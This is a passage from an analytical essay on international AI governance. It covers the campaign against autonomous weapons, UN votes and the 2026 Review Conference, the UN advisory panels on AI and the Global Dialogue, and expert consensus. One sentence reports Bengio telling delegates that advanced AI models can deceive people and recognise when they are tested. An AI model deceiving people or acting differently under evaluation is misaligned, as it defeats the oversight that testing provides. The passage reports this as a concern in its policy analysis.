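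In 2018 Guterres called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). The expert group's main product was a set of 11 guiding principles, which the convention's members endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review new weapons for legality. The principles did not oblige any state to change its plans. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) reports few other results from the group, citing disagreement over agenda items and the diverging views of China, Russia and the United States.

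The demand was changing by 2021, when the ICRC proposed a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibitions would cover weapons that target people and unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot foresee what they will strike. The Secretary-General and the campaign now support the same approach. It is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons because a treaty could let a navy keep a ship's automatic missile defences, for example, subject to rules.

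Support grew outside Geneva. In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement to the First Committee. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, and the ICRC noted that Ibero-American leaders endorsed their communiqué at a summit in March. That October, Guterres and Spoljaric first made their joint appeal for new law. According to Stop Killer Robots, Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". A deadline is useful for accountability politics because everyone can see whether governments met it, and governments missed this one.

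### "Meaningful human control"

It is usually hard to prove that a government got an idea from campaigners, but the unusual phrase "meaningful human control" makes it easier in this case. Article 36 is a small British NGO, named after the article of a 1977 treaty that obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. In April 2013 it published a paper on British policy. Ministers had promised that the country's weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what that control would involve. It proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

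Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning behind "meaningful human control" in a 2016 paper for Article 36. Almost everyone agrees that a machine should not use force with no human control at all. But a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any useful sense. "Meaningful" stands for whatever else control requires. Roff and Moyes listed predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, time to intervene, and a person who is accountable for the result.

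The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Several delegations used it at the first Geneva talks in 2014. The researchers' 2015 letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Later that year, two official Dutch advisory councils put the phrase in the title of a joint report, and the Dutch government accepted the idea. In 2018, five years after an NGO introduced the phrase, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed a mandate for the convention's members to negotiate a treaty that would "ensure meaningful human control" over the selection and attack of targets.

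American officials preferred the Pentagon's phrase about human judgment, arguing that an operator can exercise judgment by choosing when and where to launch a weapon, without controlling what it does afterwards. A homing missile already works like this, and may be more accurate than a weapon that a person steers. Britain settled on "context-appropriate human involvement".

Official texts show the result of this dispute. The 2019 guiding principles refer to human responsibility, not meaningful human control. From 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group wrote a "rolling text", a draft revised after each session. The May 2025 version uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two sides' vocabulary. That year's General Assembly resolution mentions only "the role of humans in the use of force". Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC still use "meaningful human control".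 Article 36 thus got the question of human control into every text, but its own answer, that phrase, was left out as more states had to agree.

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out in 2016 that the phrase "meaningful human control" was popular partly because nobody had defined it, so states that disagreed could all support it. The same vagueness makes it difficult to enforce. Sweijs and Romansky write that a norm spreads more easily if states can accept it, others can verify compliance, and somebody can enforce it. Meaningful human control meets the first condition reasonably well, but compliance is hard to verify because an inspector cannot see how much attention an operator paid.

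Present practice may already be setting a lower standard for human control. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems, some of them decades old, that can detect, track and fire at targets with little human help. Operators often have only seconds to approve or stop an attack they do not fully understand. Bode and Watts argued that armies have come to treat this as normal, regardless of what diplomats say about control.

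### The General Assembly votes

Austria has introduced a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly every year since 2023. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions on each resolution.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Set up talks in New York open to all states |
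| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Asked the convention's members to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

The number of yes votes is a poor measure of whether support is growing. Between 2023 and 2024 it rose by 14 in the full Assembly but fell by three in the committee, largely because of differences in attendance. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 2024 total rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes only in the Assembly. The two votes were a month apart, so these states probably had not changed their positions.

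According to Computer Weekly, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons in the 2023 committee vote. China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Several of these countries make or buy armed drones on a large scale. The United States was in neither group, but by November 2025 it was voting against even a milder resolution on AI in the military domain. The campaign had lost ground with the most important state, although the vote totals stayed about the same.

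The content of the resolutions did not get steadily stronger either. The 2024 resolution created the New York consultations, and Human Rights Watch (2024) said that the record number of yes votes highlighted an urgent need to open treaty negotiations. Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, but that autumn's resolution did not renew them and only encouraged "further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiating. Austria and its co-sponsors had evidently decided to support the Geneva group in its last year and wait for the Review Conference. The ICRC took the same approach, and its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to use the conference to launch negotiations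 on a new protocol.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Supporters of negotiations had some reason for hope. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the number a year later at more than 70, and halfway through the November conference the campaign counted 98. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the 42 had joined a statement that they were ready to negotiate and some of the 98 were only open to the idea, but support was clearly growing.

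The expert group adopted its report in September 2026, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced "positive news from Geneva" (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the same report as heavily watered down by those two countries. His newsletter openly favours a treaty, but it has the most detailed account of what came next.

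Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on a Monday. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. According to Løvold, the proposed mandate then changed.

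- Early in the week, supporters proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.
- By Thursday evening the key parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed words. "Consider and formulate" stood beside "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" beside "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly any delegate seemed to know what that was.
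- During the night it became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument without the presumption.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three it was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Rauf gives the same account of the final changes. Guterres had asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message that week, and the phrase nearly matches the start of the convention's title, "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to any negotiations.

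It is less clear how far the United States would have gone alone. It had favoured voluntary norms and helped to weaken the text earlier in the week, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel as an opponent too. But under a consensus rule a single state can block agreement, so other opponents can let it take the blame, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have blocked it themselves.

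The Swiss foreign ministry shared Thöni's favourable view of the mandate in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ministry argued, as JURIST reports, that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The mandate's wording gives the Swiss view some support, since diplomats who "elaborate" a text will do much the same work as negotiators.

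AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the result as a softened agreement to extend discussions, but critics were scathing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the result called the whole negotiating framework into question.

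The two sides largely agree on the facts, but the Swiss compare the new mandate with the old one, while the critics compare it with what 98 states wanted. The critics have the stronger argument on one point. Members must agree by consensus first on the instrument's contents and then on whether it is binding, so a single government can still undo two years of drafting in 2028.

On Keck and Sikkink's five levels, the campaign's influence looks like this:

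| Level | Result by December 2026 | How far the campaign can take credit |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | In Geneva since 2014, in the General Assembly since 2023 | A great deal, since NGOs and a UN expert raised the issue within a year |
| Stated positions | 98 states support or are open to binding rules | A good deal, as the spread of Article 36's phrase shows |
| Procedures | An expert group since 2017, one round of New York talks, a drafting mandate | Some, though the consensus rule is intact |
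| Policy | No treaty | None at the UN |
| Behaviour | In the ICRC's words, autonomous weapons are "here – and spreading fast" | No visible restraint |

Thirteen years is not unusually long for a disarmament campaign. But the results in the lower rows of the table are getting worse while those in the upper rows improve, because armies in Ukraine and elsewhere are gaining experience with weapons that the network hoped to stop before anyone used them.

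### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, foresaw much of this. Their 2021 paper in *Contemporary Security Policy*, *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign with earlier ones against blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions. They argued that the campaigners had adopted a successful formula, in which NGOs show that a weapon harms civilians indiscriminately and demand a ban on the whole category. Rosert and Sauer share the campaign's aim, but they thought the formula unsuitable because autonomous weapons differ from mines in several ways.

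Autonomy is harder to define than a landmine because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often by changing the software. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had films about the future, whereas campaigners against mines had photographs of children who had lost their legs. Mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, but autonomous weapons might learn to, so an argument based on indiscriminate harm becomes weaker as the technology improves. Finally, the leading armies expect a great deal from autonomy, while most armies could manage without mines.

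Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended that the campaign instead base its message on human dignity, arguing that it is wrong to let a machine decide that a person dies even when it identifies the right person. They also recommended asking states to accept a positive duty to keep human control over the use of force, which would avoid the need to define a forbidden class of weapon.

The campaign can fairly reply that it was already moving in that direction. In November 2019 it published its main demands for a treaty, beginning with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control. The two-tier approach followed, and campaigners now talk of "digital dehumanisation", an argument based on dignity. Only the campaign's name remains from the old formula, and it has probably been useful, since a coalition for the regulation of human-machine interaction would have struggled to attract support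 in 2012.

Defenders can also point to blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. The ban shows that a campaign can succeed without large numbers of victims. But blinding lasers are a narrow class of weapon, and armies lost little by giving them up, so the ban does not show that a campaign can succeed against weapons with more military value.

Campaigners now have the pictures of drone attacks they once lacked, but in one respect these attacks have made the problem of definition worse. Deen's report opens with the spread of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", and goes on to describe strikes on hospitals in Ukraine and children in Sudan. Human pilots steer many such drones, at least for most of the flight, and the report does not establish which of the attacks were autonomous. A reader who wants to ban what happened in Sudan may therefore want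 a ban on drones, which the campaign is not asking for.

The events of November 2026 support Rosert and Sauer's account of the problem better than their proposed solution. By then, supporters of a treaty had dropped the demand for a total ban, talked about human control for years and made repeated concessions, yet Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". A better argument about dignity will not change the vote of a government that wants the weapons badly enough, and in a forum that works by consensus, that government can block an agreement.

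A better argument might still matter in a forum that the campaign's opponents cannot block. Rauf expects the most committed states to be increasingly willing to go outside the convention, as the opponents of land mines did, if the talks of 2027 and 2028 fail. Løvold thinks these states have no other choice now. Their treaty would be harder to police than the one on mines, though. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse and watch a member state destroy them, but a software update can let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks.

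## Eminent-persons groups and the UN advisory bodies on AI

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly pressed governments from outside, but governments and the UN also ask outsiders for advice. A minister or a Secretary-General appoints a panel of well-known people and publishes their report. Guterres has done this twice on digital technology. His first panel, in 2018, covered digital technology as a whole, and his second, in 2023, covered only AI. World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact three days after the second panel's final report came out. The two texts have a good deal in common, but that alone doesn't show that the panel influenced the Compact.

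### What an eminent-persons group is

An eminent-persons group is a temporary panel that advises an international body. The convener picks members for their standing and for balance among regions and professions. Typical members are former ministers, company heads and prominent academics. They serve in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit their employers or governments. The group usually spends a year or two producing a report with recommendations, then disbands.

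Unlike an eminent-persons group, a scientific panel such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses what researchers know, reports repeatedly, and normally avoids telling governments which policy to choose. Unofficial, or "track two", diplomacy brings together private citizens from rival countries to discuss what their governments cannot yet discuss officially. At the Pugwash conferences, for example, Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. Participants in such meetings usually talk in private and do not have to report to anyone.

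These panels draw their members from a wider group that political scientists call the "Third United Nations". In 1956 Inis Claude distinguished two United Nations, the member states and the staff of the secretariats. Thomas Weiss, Tatiana Carayannis and Richard Jolly added the third in 2009. Carayannis and Weiss (2021), in *The ‘Third’ UN*, define it as the scholars, consultants, think tanks, NGOs, companies and media that work with the other two to "formulate and refine ideas". Membership is informal and lasts only as long as a person takes part.

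The category is too broad to explain much by itself, but it does describe how people move between posts. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, chaired the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. He then helped run the staff of Guterres's first panel, led a research organisation on AI and health, and in 2022 became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology.

Carayannis and Weiss credit panels and commissions with changing how governments talk and sometimes what they do, but they also describe a clear failure. In 2000 a panel on peacekeeping under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi urged the UN Secretariat to improve its capacity for analysis. That remained an aspiration, and two more panels asked for much the same thing in 2015. The resistance went back at least to Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General in the 1950s, who rejected plans for an intelligence unit because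 he thought such work belonged to the states.

### The responsibility to protect

The best-known success came from a commission outside the UN. To stop killings in Kosovo, NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's permission. Five years earlier, the Council had done very little to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, asked governments how they could respect sovereignty and still prevent mass murder. In response, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian minister who had launched the land mine talks, set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty in September 2000.

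Canada recruited twelve members for the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, chaired it. The other members included Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, a former president of the Philippines and a German general. The commission consulted people in eleven cities, from Maputo to Beijing, and published *The Responsibility to Protect* in December 2001.

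The old debate had been about a "right to intervene", which many former colonies took as a licence for strong states to invade weak ones. The commission began instead from each state's duty to protect its own population. If a state cannot or will not do this, the responsibility passes to other states. The commission also set conditions for the use of force, including that it be a last resort and have a reasonable chance of success. It asked the Security Council's permanent members not to veto a rescue unless their vital interests were at stake. If the Council failed to act, the General Assembly or a regional organisation might act instead.

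At the 2005 World Summit, about 150 heads of state and government accepted the commission's main idea in two paragraphs of the summit's final text. They agreed that each state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to take collective action if a government manifestly fails to do so, but only through the Security Council and case by case. They kept the phrase "responsibility to protect" but left out the conditions for using force, the restraint on vetoes and every way to act without the Council's approval, all of which would have constrained the great powers.

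The phrase "responsibility to protect" was new, so its path is easy to follow. Over nearly four years, it went from the commission to a UN panel on security threats in 2004, of which Evans was also a member, then to a report by Annan, and finally to the summit.

### The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, 2018–2019

Guterres chose the 20 members of his first technology panel himself and announced them in July 2018. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired it. The other members were entrepreneurs, academics, campaigners and serving ministers from countries including Norway and Botswana. They included Vint Cerf, who helped to design the internet and works for Google, and the French economist Jean Tirole. The panel and its staff consulted more than 4,000 people from 104 states.

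The UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation published its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. Most of it dealt with internet access, digital skills, human rights and security. On AI, the panel wanted systems whose decisions people can explain, human accountability for their use, and audits against engineering and ethical standards. It also held that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. The panel described three possible institutional models without choosing one. It favoured a UN envoy on technology and a global commitment on digital cooperation for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020.

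No such agreement followed on the panel's timetable, but UN officials kept building on its work. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024) traces the sequence from the panel's 2019 report through Guterres's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) and *Our Common Agenda* (2021) to the negotiations on the Compact. The 2020 roadmap contained the first proposal for an advisory body on AI. The panel's influence was mostly procedural, since it helped to create an envoy and, indirectly, another panel.

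### The High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024

Guterres convened the second group for twelve months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, he chose its 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations. eTrade for all's *Interim Report* names the chairs as Carme Artigas, then Spain's minister for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The members came from government, business, universities and civil society, and included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

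The group worked fast. Its interim report came out "a mere two months" after it was formed, as Kaye remarked in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). Consultation came mostly afterwards. The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), lists these efforts:

- 18 "deep dives" into particular subjects, with more than 500 experts
- more than 250 written submissions
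- a survey of about 350 experts on risks and another of about 120 on opportunities
- more than 40 meetings with governments, UN agencies and other groups

The members met three times in person, in New York, Geneva and Singapore. They describe the result as a "majority consensus", which means no member had to endorse every point.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, begins its case for a UN role with the countries left out elsewhere. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The count of seven is weak evidence, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's seven members could be party to all of them. The sample also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which almost every state has endorsed. Still, most countries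 had no part in the groups where governments were discussing the most advanced AI.

The Advisory Body's answer was a set of light institutions, most of them for sharing knowledge, money and advice.

| Recommendation, September 2024 | What the Global Digital Compact contains | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An international scientific panel with an annual report and quarterly digests | A commitment to establish one, with balanced geographic representation | The panel, which the Assembly created in August 2025 |
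| 2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year | A commitment to start one alongside existing UN meetings | The Global Dialogue, once a year |
| 3. A standards exchange, with a register of definitions and a forum to debate them | A call for standards organisations to work together | An online database that three standards organisations launched in 2025, without the wider forum |
| 4. A network of UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data | Promises to help developing countries build capacity, but no network | A network in preparation, with support from more than 20 countries |
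| 5. A global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General suggest voluntary ways to finance capacity-building | A proposal from Guterres, who was asking for $3 billion in February 2026 |
| 6. A global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | The working group, whose report is due in the Assembly's 2026–27 session |
| 7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a plan for an office on all digital technology | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, since January 2025 |

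ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the Compact's AI commitments. The figure for the capacity network comes from Guterres's July 2026 speech, as Johnson reports.

Governments were most willing to accept the panel and the dialogue, which require them only to read reports and hold discussions. They also accepted an office, but gave it responsibility for all digital technology and built it on an existing staff. The fund would have cost money, and in July 2026 Guterres was still describing public support for AI capacity in poorer countries as "a rounding error". A framework for training data would have affected copyright, privacy and the business of AI companies, and governments moved it into a broader discussion of data.

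### The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Compact committed governments to hold a dialogue but left its details, including what it would produce, for them to negotiate later. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a draft from March 2025 under which the two co-chairs would only write a summary of each meeting. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a more ambitious version from that May. Whenever the dialogue met in New York, the co-chairs would also consult governments on a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt. The resolution that the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025 does not provide for a declaration. It keeps the summaries and asks the second meeting's co-chairs to look for common understandings among governments on priorities.

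In January 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* warned against letting the first meeting become "two days of scripted national statements". It recommended treating the first two meetings as a single process and using the months between them to prepare more structured proposals.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Advisory Body measured success by the number of countries taking part, and by that measure the meeting was a great improvement on the summits and clubs.

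The formal outcome was the co-chairs' summary, which binds nobody. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI offers great benefits, provided governments weigh them against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
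3. Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These closely match the meeting's agenda, for which the United Nations had announced four themes beforehand: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI with compatible rules, and human rights. Governments had negotiated the topics behind those themes a year earlier, so the convergence partly predates the meeting. The safety theme changed most. It became a statement about cooperation, although Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel, had told the delegates that advanced AI models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them.

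CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil society groups asked for the summary to include prohibitions, for instance on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. None of the four areas contains one. There was more progress on child protection, with Guterres proposing a pledge under which companies would test AI for safety before children could use it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also describes similar commitments on children at a summit that France hosted the same summer.

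A fair judgement of the meeting depends on what one thinks the alternative was. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a "rare opportunity" at a time when other routes to cooperation are shrinking. That is a good reason to hold such meetings, but it is little evidence of what they achieve. The president of the General Assembly has already appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second meeting, on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Assembly will review the Dialogue and the Compact later that year.

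### Did the Advisory Body write the Compact's agenda?

OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the Advisory Body's seven recommendations "provided inspiration" for the governments that adopted the Compact. That is doubtful because Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations on the Compact, issued several drafts while the Advisory Body was still working.

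| Date | Text | Main content on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2023 | Advisory Body, interim report | Seven functions for global governance, no institutions |
| 1 April 2024 | Compact, "zero draft" | Scientific panel reporting every six months, annual dialogue, $100 million fund, office for digital technology |
| 15 May 2024 | Compact, first revision | Panel also covers other new technologies; dialogue becomes an "International Contact Group" |
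| 26 June 2024 | Compact, second revision | Panel covers AI only and reports yearly; dialogue returns; fund has no target amount |
| 11 July 2024 | Compact, third revision | AI objective has its final wording |
| 19 September 2024 | Advisory Body, final report | Seven recommendations |
| 22 September 2024 | Compact, adopted text | Panel, dialogue, voluntary financing options in place of a fund |

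The final report cannot have been the source of most of this, because the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) already had some counterpart to each of the seven recommendations more than five months earlier. Besides the four items in the table, the draft called for common AI standards, partnerships to train people and share computing power, and talks on shared definitions for data.

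The interim report is a more likely source. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) suggested an independent, expert-led assessment of AI "say every six months", and the zero draft gave its panel the same interval. The report's title also reappears in the draft's objective of governing new technologies, including AI, "for humanity". The clearest borrowing is in the United Nations' later *Global Digital Compact Rev 2*, which commits governments to "assess the future directions and implications of AI systems". The first function in the interim report is to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI", and the zero draft has nothing like this phrase.

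A borrowed phrase shows that a drafter had read the interim report, but the drafter may have taken the institutions from somewhere else. The Advisory Body expressly declined to choose a model in that report, and other people had been proposing a scientific panel on AI for years. Gill's office supported both the Advisory Body and the talks on the Compact, so the same officials could pass ideas in either direction. The Advisory Body also briefed governments throughout 2024, so diplomats may have heard its ideas before the public did.

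Governments did not adopt two proposals in the final report that went further than the drafts of the Compact: holding two dialogues a year, and using them to share information about serious AI incidents. The report came out three days before the Compact was adopted, too late to change it, but governments had another eleven months before they adopted the detailed resolution of August 2025. That resolution provides for one meeting a year and does not list incidents among its topics. The drafts may even have influenced the Advisory Body on how often the panel should report. They changed from six-monthly to annual reports in June 2024, and the Advisory Body also recommended an annual report that September.

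Governments also decided what stayed in the Global Digital Compact. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) and *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) show them changing the dialogue's name and then changing it back, removing the sum specified for the fund, and replacing "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding". The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), went to governments under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected in the run-up to the summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). On the day of the summit, Russia proposed an amendment to the wider pact to which leaders had attached the Compact, and the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 to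 set the amendment aside. This fits the argument in Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that states remain the decisive actors in AI diplomacy even when many others take part.

The only visible trace of the final report in the Compact is a request that Guterres take the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund into account when he suggests financing options. By then governments had already replaced the proposed fund with a request for ideas.

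Most likely, the interim report supplied some of the language and helped set the list of topics, UN officials and the two lead countries then turned the topics into institutions, and governments weakened them. The final report mostly endorsed what was already in the draft Compact. Without the Advisory Body, the Compact would probably still have had a scientific panel and some kind of dialogue, but it is less clear whether governments would have accepted them so easily. By contrast, the phrase "responsibility to protect" had no rival source and took four years to reach a summit.

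### How panels can have an effect

Even a panel that originates few ideas can make agreement easier. Diplomats draft long texts under deadlines while nearly 200 governments scrutinize the wording, so they welcome sentences that a balanced group has already accepted. Members from rival countries have argued over that wording in private, so it is less likely to contain anything one side will immediately reject. This is how "responsibility to protect" replaced "right to intervene", and it is probably why the phrase about future directions and implications entered the Global Digital Compact without dispute.

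Panels also give governments political cover. A minister who cannot publicly accept an American or a Chinese plan can accept the recommendation of a UN panel with members from both countries. The evidence for this on AI is circumstantial, since diplomats rarely explain why they dropped an objection. Political cover can also help governments avoid acting. The paragraph on the fund let donors welcome the Advisory Body's work and ask for a study without paying anything that year.

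The Advisory Body filtered out radical options largely by itself. In June 2023 Guterres had said that he would favour an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Advisory Body's interim report that December listed 15 tasks for global governance, including enforcement, verification, and an emergency response capacity with "off-switches". It estimated that each of these three might take 36 months to set up, which would have been until December 2026. The UN has none of them. The final report did not recommend them either, but moved them to a closing discussion of what might become necessary if the risks grew.

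People who think advanced AI needs enforceable limits can reasonably complain that the experts gave up on such limits before diplomats had asked them to. The Canadian commission instead included its boldest ideas and left governments to decide. Governments rejected them, so boldness may not have gained the commission much in 2005. But the commission had published a specific proposal on vetoes, and in 2015 more than 100 states signed a code of conduct promising not to vote against credible efforts to stop mass atrocities.

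The Advisory Body wrote that its preference for light institutions might change "if or when risks become more acute", but it did not say how acute they would have to be or who would judge. Supporters of a stronger institution can now point to the scientific panel's warning of June 2026 and argue that the condition has been met, while governments that disagree can answer that the Advisory Body never set a threshold.

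## Expert communities and the proposal for a scientific panel on AI

The Advisory Body did not say who would judge whether the risks of AI had become more acute. Much of that work now falls to a panel of 40 experts, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its promoters wanted an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports give governments a common starting point for climate talks. According to one theory in political science, whether governments listen to experts in this way depends heavily on how much the experts agree.

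### Shared knowledge and shared values

In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas described groups that he called epistemic communities, from the Greek word for knowledge. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. In Haas's account its members have four things in common:

1. values that give them a reason to act
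2. causal beliefs, meaning an understanding of what produces a problem and which policies would reduce it
3. tests of validity, meaning standards for deciding which evidence counts
4. a policy aim, such as cleaning up a sea

Haas had studied the Mediterranean, where the UN sponsored research on pollution in the 1970s. Algeria's leaders at first suspected that rich countries wanted pollution controls to hold poor ones back. Haas found that governments, including Algeria's, took stronger measures once marine scientists gained influence within those governments. He argued that governments rely on such experts most when they are unsure what their interests require.

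In Keck and Sikkink's account, by contrast, shared values hold advocacy networks together, and members can campaign without agreeing on much else. Opponents of land mines, for example, did not need a theory of land mines to campaign against them. The contrast is partly one of emphasis, because Haas also included shared values in his definition of an epistemic community. But he suggested a way to tell an epistemic community from an interest group. An epistemic community would withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermined its causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. The same test can be applied to campaigners. Someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person has no reason to change position if machines turn out to be more accurate than soldiers.

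### Do AI experts form an epistemic community?

AI experts agree on how quickly the technology has improved and on many of the harms it already causes, but they disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the research behind modern AI. Bengio and Hinton warn that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, but LeCun has called such fears preposterous. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

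Experts who disagree about a probability can still share tests of validity, but AI experts have trouble agreeing on those tests too. Bengio told reporters in September 2026 that scientists should separate what they know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). He added that experts still disagree about the extrapolation. Climate scientists also extrapolate, but they have well-tested physics and long temperature records, while AI researchers have only a few years of test scores.

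Economists have similar difficulty agreeing on how AI will affect jobs. In the UN transcript of a July 2026 press conference, Bengio says that economists who reach different conclusions usually have "a different mental picture" of where AI will go. More data about the present will not settle that disagreement.

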